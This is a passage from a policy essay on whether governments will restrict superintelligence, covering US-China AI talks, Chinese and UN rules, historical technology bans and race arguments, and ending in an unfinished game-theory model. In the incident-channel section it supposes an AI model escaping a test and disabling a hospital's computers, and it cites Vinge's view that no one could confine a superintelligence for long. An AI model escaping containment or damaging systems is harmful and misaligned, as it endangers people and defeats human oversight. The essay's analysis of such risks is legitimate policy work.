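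But Xi did not propose a limit on training compute or a penalty for exceeding one. A government could say the same thing while building ever more powerful systems, as long as it expected to keep control of them.

Xi also did not say which humans should have control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI suggest that the answer is the Communist Party, since they protect its authority at least as much as they protect users. The rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

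China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, come closer to protecting basic rights. The draft the internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. A European regulator could defend both requirements by citing the right to life and health.

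Neither set of rules would do much to stop a singularity, because both regulate services that people use. The 2023 rules expressly exempt research on systems that a company does not offer to the public in China. They would not cover a Chinese laboratory that built a superintelligence and kept it in-house, and neither would most European rules.

Meanwhile, the state is promoting AI heavily. A plan from August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). This is consistent with Xi's words if he means that the state should supervise AI, but it does not suggest that he wants to slow AI down.

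China might restrict superintelligence sooner than a democracy would. Its ruling party tolerates no rivals, so it has reason to fear a machine it cannot control, and it can close a laboratory without winning a parliamentary vote. The restriction might make Chinese citizens safer, but the party would impose it mainly to keep power rather than to protect their rights.

### A dialogue with two descriptions

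Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session under Trump took place in September, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024.

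On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The next exchange was to happen by November. The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

China's account differed. Its commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and that follow-up work would continue there (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's account of the November meeting still uses "artificial intelligence".

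Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". The phrase "human control" could easily become ambiguous in the same way, since an American general and a Chinese party official may mean control by different people.

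The talks are also part of a trade negotiation, so officials who discuss AI safety in the same meetings as tariffs can offer a concession on one to gain something on the other. That might help them reach a deal on AI, but a dispute over soybeans could also make the deal collapse.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

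### What came out of the November meeting

Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen. That meeting may count as the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session for experts.

Bessent reported the main result of the talks, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people "involved in any military decisions" made with AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

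In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. The 2026 version covers many more decisions, but the only evidence for it is one official's account in a television interview. It is also vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's recommendation is still "involved" in the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war, and that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions.

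The agreement would probably save lives if both armies kept to it. But it limits only one use of AI, not how capable AI can become, so a laboratory in either country could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

The incident channel may be more useful. If an American model escaped from a test and shut down a Shanghai hospital's computers, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it, which would reduce the risk of retaliation even if both countries kept racing. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report, or what each side must tell the other. The American government can also only pass on what it knows, and the accord does not require companies to report incidents. OpenAI noticed some of its own months late.

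### Restrictions aimed at the other side

The Trump administration restricts China's access to one precursor to superintelligence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Remote access lets a company rent chips in another country and train a model on them without importing anything.

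The United States also limits exports of the chips themselves. Bessent said after the summit that the government would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it still licenses some, including Nvidia's H200.

A government that rejects AI regulation at home will therefore accept strict controls when it thinks a rival would otherwise benefit. This is good evidence that states will restrict progress toward superintelligence, but almost no evidence that they will do so to protect rights. The controls leave American laboratories free to train whatever they like. The licensed sales make little sense as a way to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but much more as a way to earn money while keeping a lead.

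The controls may also make China less willing to hold back. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think more curbs will only push the country's companies to become self-sufficient. They also claim that Washington asked for AI talks because it fears losing the race, which is a convenient message for Beijing to spread before a negotiation.

China could also apply pressure by again restricting exports of rare earths. Its suspension of a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China badly needs to stop the escalation of export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

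Xi has a reason to sound responsible about AI whatever he believes, since the United States is more likely to sell chips to a partner than to a reckless competitor. Trump's refusals could also be partly tactical. If he meant to offer American restraint in exchange for Chinese concessions, he would be unwise to promise it beforehand. Outsiders cannot see the private negotiating positions, so they should give most weight to acts that require a government to give something up, such as stopping one of its own companies' training runs. The chip controls cost American companies sales, but they are meant to hold back another country.

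### The United Nations

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was developing faster than the world's ability to govern it. He asked, on safety grounds, for common standards and ways to catch risks before they become hard to manage, according to the Swedish report *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (Andersen, 2026). He has no power to make any country comply.

The UN Security Council, which held a briefing on AI later that month, has more power. When it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose measures that bind every UN member. In theory, it could order states to stop work on superintelligence, as it has ordered particular countries to stop nuclear programmes.

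The United States and China can each veto any such order. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen show that the policy has not changed. The Council's powers also depend on a threat to peace, so a ban would formally rest on security even if every ambassador who voted for it had cited human rights.

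### Countries without a leading laboratory

Few other governments call superintelligence a violation of rights, although they have the best reason to do so. For most of them, it is something that foreigners may build, and their citizens would share the danger without any vote on it.

In 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The declaration also mentions human rights, but it does not commit the signatories to restricting AI.

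Since then most of these countries have focused on sharing in the benefits. India concluded in its AI guidelines of November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. South Korea went further with an act that took effect in January 2026, which supports its AI industry but also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. The countries that formed partnerships with China in Shanghai presumably want the technology too.

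Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gives independence as another reason. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should work together, and that in AI this would spare them from choosing between dominant states and giant technology companies. A country with that aim might well build more AI of its own. Britain, whose ministers oppose Sobel's ban, is in a similar position.

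A few of these governments have more influence than the size of their AI industries suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory they use. By cutting off these supplies, the three governments could slow a superintelligence project in America or China far more than a UN resolution could.

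The Dutch government already blocks sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, under American pressure and for security reasons. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off supplies to American laboratories over an AI system that does not exist yet, because all three depend on the United States for their defence.

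## How states have treated other technologies judged unethical or too dangerous

Few current governments want to stop superintelligence, but governments have given up other technologies that they thought immoral or too dangerous. Campaigners for a ban rely on this history. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that states already restrict dangerous technology without becoming totalitarian. They cite chemical weapons bans and nuclear arms treaties. They are right, but past restrictions had different motives and very different results, and the nuclear treaties left most nuclear-armed countries with their weapons.

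### Human reproductive cloning

Reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as another person, is the closest precedent for a ban on moral grounds. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. By November, states had unanimously adopted UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), a moral commitment with no legal force. Article 11 lists reproductive cloning as an example of a practice that is contrary to human dignity and should not be permitted. The United Nations (2005) later cited this article in its own declaration.

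Two months later, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) imposed a binding ban on any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Governments cannot make exceptions for public safety or public health. The protocol is much stricter than the Council's AI convention, which does not cover national defence.

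The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) objects to human cloning mainly because of "instrumentalisation", which means making a person as a tool for somebody else's plans. It also says that people are freer when chance decides their genes than when another person does. Even if somebody could imagine a case in which the clone was not a tool, the report says this would not justify cloning. This reasoning resembles the argument from domination against superintelligence, because in both arguments one party's power over another can be wrong even if it does no harm.

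By November 2025, 24 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had ratified its protocol banning human cloning, according to the Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Britain and Germany have not signed it, although both ban reproductive cloning at home. A country can join the protocol only if it also joins the Council's convention on biomedicine, which forbids creating human embryos for research. British law allows this, so Britain would have to change its research rules to join the protocol.

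The same dispute about embryos prevented a worldwide treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed one that would ban only reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, the cloning of embryos to obtain cells for treating disease. In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. A year later the UN gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*.

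The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, so only 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The declaration calls on states to ban all human cloning insofar as it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, India and the Netherlands voted against it because they thought this wording could mean a total ban. But according to the UN press release on the vote, Britain's delegate complained that the Assembly had missed its chance to ban reproductive cloning, and Singapore's delegate said that states still unanimously wanted that ban. China also voted no, and said it would continue to oppose reproductive cloning.

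States failed to agree on a treaty, even though hardly any of them disagreed with its original aim, because therapeutic and reproductive cloning begin in the same way. In both cases a scientist makes a cloned embryo, which could lead to a medical treatment or, if someone implants it in a womb, to a cloned baby. Negotiators would face the same problem with superintelligence. Many governments might agree never to build it and then spend years arguing about AI that automates research, since that could lead to superintelligence but also to new drugs.

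Instead, countries restricted human cloning mainly through national laws. Britain passed its ban in 2001. The United States voted for the UN declaration, but Congress has never passed a ban. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

It is hard to know how much the bans have done to prevent human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would have meant many miscarriages and probably some severe disabilities. Most infertile couples have better options, and no army wants clones. India's delegate mentioned doubts about safety, success and usefulness as well as ethics. States banned cloning partly because they thought it degraded people, but they also gave up almost nothing by banning it.

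### Genome editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. Any changes he made could pass to the children's descendants, which is why people call this heritable genome editing.

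China had guidelines against such experiments, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

Other countries had acted earlier. The Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which 31 countries have ratified, forbids changes to the genome that aim to alter a person's descendants. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it. As with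 cloning, there is no binding worldwide treaty.

Heritable editing could become far more valuable than cloning because it might one day prevent inherited diseases or raise people's abilities. The ban may therefore come under more pressure as the technique gets safer. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to use.

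He Jiankui's experiment also shows a problem with punishing people afterwards. He seriously wronged three children, but the rest of the world was in no danger, and China could still arrest him and change its laws. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review by an American research group, points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much of the technology people built, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A ban on genome editing that fails three times in ten years still counts as a success, but a ban on superintelligence might have to work every time.

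### Biological weapons and a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closest to what campaigners want for superintelligence, because it bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling an entire class of weapons. Nearly every country has joined. The ban was partly moral, since the preamble calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind."

But the main reasons were military. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were slow and unreliable on a battlefield and that the United States could deter attacks with its nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so American work on them might have helped poorer countries get a weapon that could threaten the United States.

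The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

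AI Impacts treats this programme as the best example of a government doing something widely seen as unethical because it expected to keep the work secret. The convention partly worked, since the United States complied and most countries have never had such a programme. But the breach lasted almost two decades, even though the programme needed thousands of staff. An AI laboratory with a few hundred researchers and a data centre that also runs ordinary services might be easier to hide, although its electricity use would be hard to conceal.

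Moral condemnation also looks like a weak safeguard, because Soviet diplomats joined in condemning the weapons while their government kept making them.

### Control of the atomic bomb

The first plan to control nuclear weapons was more ambitious than any treaty that followed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity in every country, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working.

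The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and agree on controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side had good reason to distrust the other's timetable. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have let in inspectors and stopped its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was building them.

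In December 1946 the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five also promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline.

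The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, as did American and Soviet promises to defend their allies, which gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs.

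A similar deal on AI would let the United States and China keep building superintelligence while stopping everyone else. Their own laboratories could still cause a singularity. Yudkowsky and Soares reject such a deal and want governments to bind themselves as well as companies. That makes the Biological Weapons Convention a better precedent for their proposal than the nuclear treaties they cite.

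States have also tried to ban nuclear weapons because of the suffering they cause. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. If countries without a leading AI laboratory wrote a treaty against superintelligence on human-rights grounds, the most likely result is probably that many governments would sign it, but none of those able to build superintelligence.

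### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, one of very few times they have banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. A Chinese company had already put one on sale that year, and the American armed forces were developing others. Campaigners, including the Red Cross, argued that deliberately blinding a soldier for life was needlessly cruel.

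Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they could already stop enemy soldiers in other ways, and cheap lasers might have blinded their own troops. The protocol is also narrow. It bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but does not expressly forbid developing them, and it still allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs. A similar rule for AI would forbid governments from using a superintelligence for certain purposes but let them build one.

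Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They raise a similar moral objection, that a machine should not decide to kill somebody. UN talks on them began in 2014 under the same convention that produced the laser ban, but had led to no binding rules by the autumn of 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

Most countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to call for completing the talks. The United States and Russia voted against. Secretary-General Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026. The expert group had a draft text, and its mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. The agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached that month covers some of the same issues.

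Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers mostly in their greater military value. Drones that can find their own targets keep working when the enemy jams their radio link, which happens constantly in Ukraine. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. An army can therefore object to these weapons on moral grounds and still want them ready in case a rival uses them first.

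### Where superintelligence fits

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the entries for superintelligence describe what governments could reasonably believe today.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Moral revulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | None | Low | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Very strong | Many national bans, no global treaty, no confirmed births |
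| Heritable genome editing | Low | Low now, perhaps high later | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Strong | Bans in most countries with a policy, three known children |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | None | Dozens of states | Hard | Very strong | Nearly universal ban, one huge breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None, but reactors are valuable | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Strong | Slower spread, nine armed states |
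| Blinding lasers | Low | Low | Several states | Easy once used | Strong | Ban on use and transfer |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Moderate | Many states and companies | Hard | Strong but uneven | No treaty |
| Superintelligence | Perhaps very high | Perhaps very high | A few companies in two countries | Large data centres are visible, but not their purpose | Divided | Undecided |

Military value predicts whether states will give up a technology better than moral revulsion does. People feel strong revulsion at both nuclear weapons and cloning, but states have given up only cloning. The bans that owe most to moral feeling cover cloning, genome editing and blinding lasers, and none of them deprived an army of anything it badly wanted. This weakens the prediction that states will restrict superintelligence for the sake of basic rights.

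Commercial value also makes superintelligence harder to restrict. A government that gives it up may lose tax revenue, new medicines and the support of its largest companies, as well as a military capability. None of the weapons in the table attracted nearly as much investment.

The small number of capable actors is the most encouraging factor. Two governments could stop most of the work today, which was never true of cloning. This may not last, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce while superintelligence still seems far away and voters are least worried about it.

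In these respects, superintelligence is most like nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests that, mainly for security reasons, states will restrict particular uses and the leading countries will agree to limit everyone else. A complete ban that includes the United States and China seems unlikely on this comparison.

That forecast could change if governments stopped believing they could control a superintelligence. They would see little military value in a weapon that might kill its owner and no commercial value in a product that might destroy its customers. Superintelligence would then look more like biological weapons in 1969, when Nixon gave them up without asking for anything in return. So the two most important entries depend more on what presidents and generals expect superintelligence to do than on what it would actually do.

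### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

Treaties are only part of this history. In December 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that people greatly exaggerate how inevitable technology is. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody feels pressure to build a technology that costs its makers more than it gives them.
2. A superintelligence that would probably destroy the world is in that group, whatever its makers hope.
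3. Even when a technology is valuable, people often slow it down for reasons of safety or ethics.
4. So the economic forces behind a technology are weaker than most people think, and slowing AI would not be a strange thing to do.

Grace gives many examples for the third step, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She reports that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Stigma can also restrain countries without a treaty. Grace notes that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

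Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in more detail, and AI Impacts summarises the results:

| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year in costs | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to research |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans and costly safety rules |
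| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives | Medical ethics and review boards |

Regulators in these cases had little reason to approve the technology, because people blame them much more for approving something that goes wrong than for a benefit that never arrives. An AI licensing agency might behave the same way, and could restrict superintelligence strictly even if no minister ever called superintelligence a violation of rights.

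Accidents also contributed to opposition to nuclear power. Opponents still cite Fukushima, and much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to build safer reactors. The AI incidents of 2026 have not had a similar effect on governments so far, but unlike Chernobyl, they killed nobody.

The obvious reply to Grace is that these technologies offered much less advantage than superintelligence would. A country that bans nuclear power pays more for electricity, but the ban doesn't let a neighbour with reactors conquer it. The benefits were also shared among many people. Cleaner air helps everyone a little, so no company could collect most of the value of replacing coal. AI Impacts accepts this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because nobody knows whether decision-makers were giving up $10 billion or $1 trillion. It expects AI's value to be easier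 to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and mentions Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

Weapons would answer this reply better, since they do offer an advantage over rivals. But Grace concedes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be on her list only because they are not very useful. That is hard to believe about nuclear weapons, given how much nine governments spend on keeping them.

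Restraint also tends to weaken when the stakes rise. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Their vaccines were less effective, partly because the best medical research was in the countries that kept the rules. A government might still conclude that it can get ahead by being less careful.

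Grace's second step holds up better against the reply than her third. If nobody could control a superintelligence, building one would give no advantage, however large the benefits looked beforehand. She admits that decision-makers might be "very committed to being wrong" about this, and Trump calls the danger a hoax. The disagreement is then mainly about whether leaders will recognise the danger in time.

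Scientists may be able to restrain a technology when politicians do not, but mostly at an early stage. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering research until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A huge number of researchers have already built careers on AI, so it is probably too late for a taboo on AI research as a whole. A taboo on trying to build superintelligence may still be possible, because nobody has invented it yet, and researchers from the same group argue that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread.

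### How much a few cases can prove

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people always build a technology if it is valuable and possible. Geoengineering and human challenge trials both come close to being one, though there are doubts about who would have gained from them.

Researchers cannot use these examples to estimate the probability that states will restrict superintelligence. They would need a list of all the technologies that people seriously considered giving up, including the ones people went on to build, and nobody has that list. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it is poorly suited to measuring how common they are. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering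 and weapons, the cases most relevant to superintelligence, only as plausible examples that nobody there has investigated.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that states and companies delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more study. The count alone doesn't show how common restraint is, because 160 technologies abandoned out of 200 considered would make it normal, while 160 out of 20,000 would make it rare. Historians also probably miss some cases, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

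The causes of a ban are also hard to separate. States readily call a technology immoral when they have no use for it, so moral revulsion and low military value often occur together, and a few cases are not enough to determine which one produced the ban. The table above rates each technology on five features. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the six past cases cover at most six. None of these cases combines very high military value with very high commercial value, so the forecast for superintelligence extrapolates beyond the table.

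Choosing different cases would also change the forecast. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were profitable, and many countries could make them. Governments still agreed to phase them out, starting with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, because they were destroying the ozone layer. This case makes a global ban look much more achievable than the weapons cases do, but companies had developed substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Superintelligence would resemble this case only if narrower AI could provide most of the same benefits, and narrower AI is unlikely to provide the military advantage that governments hope to gain from superintelligence.

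## Competition between states: arguments and formal models

Past bans are a poor guide to how rival governments would treat superintelligence, so several writers have reasoned from the incentives that rivalry creates. The best-known argument is that fear will not stop governments from developing superintelligence, because a country that bans it only ensures that someone else will get it.

### Vinge's case against a ban

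Vinge made this argument in 1993, in a single paragraph of his essay on the singularity. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so attractive that somebody will pursue it, whatever the law forbids.
3. A ban therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
4. So if a singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it.

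The third step works well against a ban in one country, because "someone else" can be any other country. But the conclusion is about a world where every government is afraid. If they all enforced a ban, only a cheating government or a well-hidden private group could develop the technology first. The leading AI models now need large data centres, which are hard to hide, so the argument is weaker against a joint ban than Vinge's readers might have thought in 1993.

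The first step also conflicts with another part of the essay. Vinge argues that nobody could confine a superintelligence for long, and that safety rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. If he is right, winning the race brings no lasting advantage, as Katja Grace also argues.

He could answer that the advantage comes from the earlier steps. Each new model earns money and helps the army, and nobody knows in advance which one will be the first that people cannot control. A government that pursues each advantage could therefore end up with a singularity it never wanted. This version of the argument is harder to answer because it doesn't need anyone to want a superintelligence.

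### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came to the opposite conclusion in a Wired essay (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines out of single molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves out of control. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous research.

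His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he attributed to how easily terrorists and hostile states could have copied them. This reverses Vinge's third step, because the leader's own work lets others get the technology. The point applies well to AI, because a thief can copy for almost nothing the model weights that a developer spent a fortune to produce. But Vinge could cite the same case, because the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme.

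Joy also worried that a race is very hard to end once it begins. Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic project, yet the physicists kept working after Germany surrendered. According to the Wired essay, they went ahead with the first test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world. Some AI laboratory staff have continued their work even though they put the risk from their own field above 10%, more than 30,000 times as high.

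The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide" for a country and would deny treatments to people with cancer. It would also drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He added that there was no single nanotechnology project to close, because engineers in every industry were making things smaller.

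The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Their dispute was over how much to give up, and Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. By that standard, he could consider a ban on AI that redesigns itself, because the restriction is narrow. A ban on all very large training runs is closer to what he opposed.

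He took comfort from computer viruses, whose damage was far less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks. Defenders had learned to cope with viruses, and he expected a much stronger response to anything deadlier. But defenders learned by recovering from one attack after another, and people may not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

### Before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

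In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), the AI researchers Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments are unlikely to stop AGI at any point. They were building an AGI system, so they had a stake in the answer. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is coming fairly soon. The name refers to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

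Before that moment, they said, a ban would affect products people like. No government would make everyone go back from Google to the search engines of 1997 just because modern search is a step towards AGI. Officials also could not tell dangerous research from harmless research, since a workshop of about a dozen experts had failed to agree on a definitive test. And if one country slowed down, others would speed up.

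After the Sputnik moment, AGI would look too valuable to give up. Diplomats would negotiate slowly while the technology advanced quickly, and a country that cheated would be much harder to catch than one that tests nuclear bombs. Goertzel and Pitt thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would leave the work to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics. The one way they saw for a treaty to succeed was if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, which might give governments time to build a system like the one that controls nuclear weapons.

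Their argument considers the moment when people see how useful AGI is, but leaves out the possibility that they will also see its dangers. An accident that killed thousands might change what voters want faster than a better chatbot would.

### How these arguments have fared

Events have tested some of these premises, and Vinge's claim that a singularity is possible has held up well. He wrote that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s and nobody would manage to automate its design. That did not happen, and AI now does much of the research at one leading AI developer.

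His claim about governments is untested. No government with a leading laboratory has acted as if it were in deadly fear, and no country has banned advanced AI, so nobody has seen whether a rival would take the lead after a ban. American and Chinese conduct so far suggests that each would try.

The EU has banned several uses of narrow AI, such as inferring workers' emotions, mostly to protect basic rights. Goertzel and Pitt were therefore partly wrong when they called it absurd to imagine a modern government holding back AI already in use. They were right that governments would not give up the underlying technology.

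They were also right that AGI is hard to define, as the disputes over the American bill show. But lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by setting thresholds for training compute.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could reasonably be called the Sputnik moment. Four years later, two countries have bills to ban superintelligence but there is no treaty, roughly as Goertzel and Pitt expected. However, four years is a short time for a treaty, and the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted three times as long.

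### A race in numbers

These writers mostly treat the race as either stoppable or unstoppable. A simple game shows how whether it can be stopped may depend on the size of the danger. Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains 10 points, the state that comes second loses 10, and both lose 90 in a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 0, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. All these values are invented.

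Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence, and suppose for now that *p* is the same whether one state races or both do. A state that races alone gains 10 points with probability 1 − *p* and loses 90 with probability *p*, so its average payoff is 10 − 100*p*. The table shows one state's average payoff in each case.

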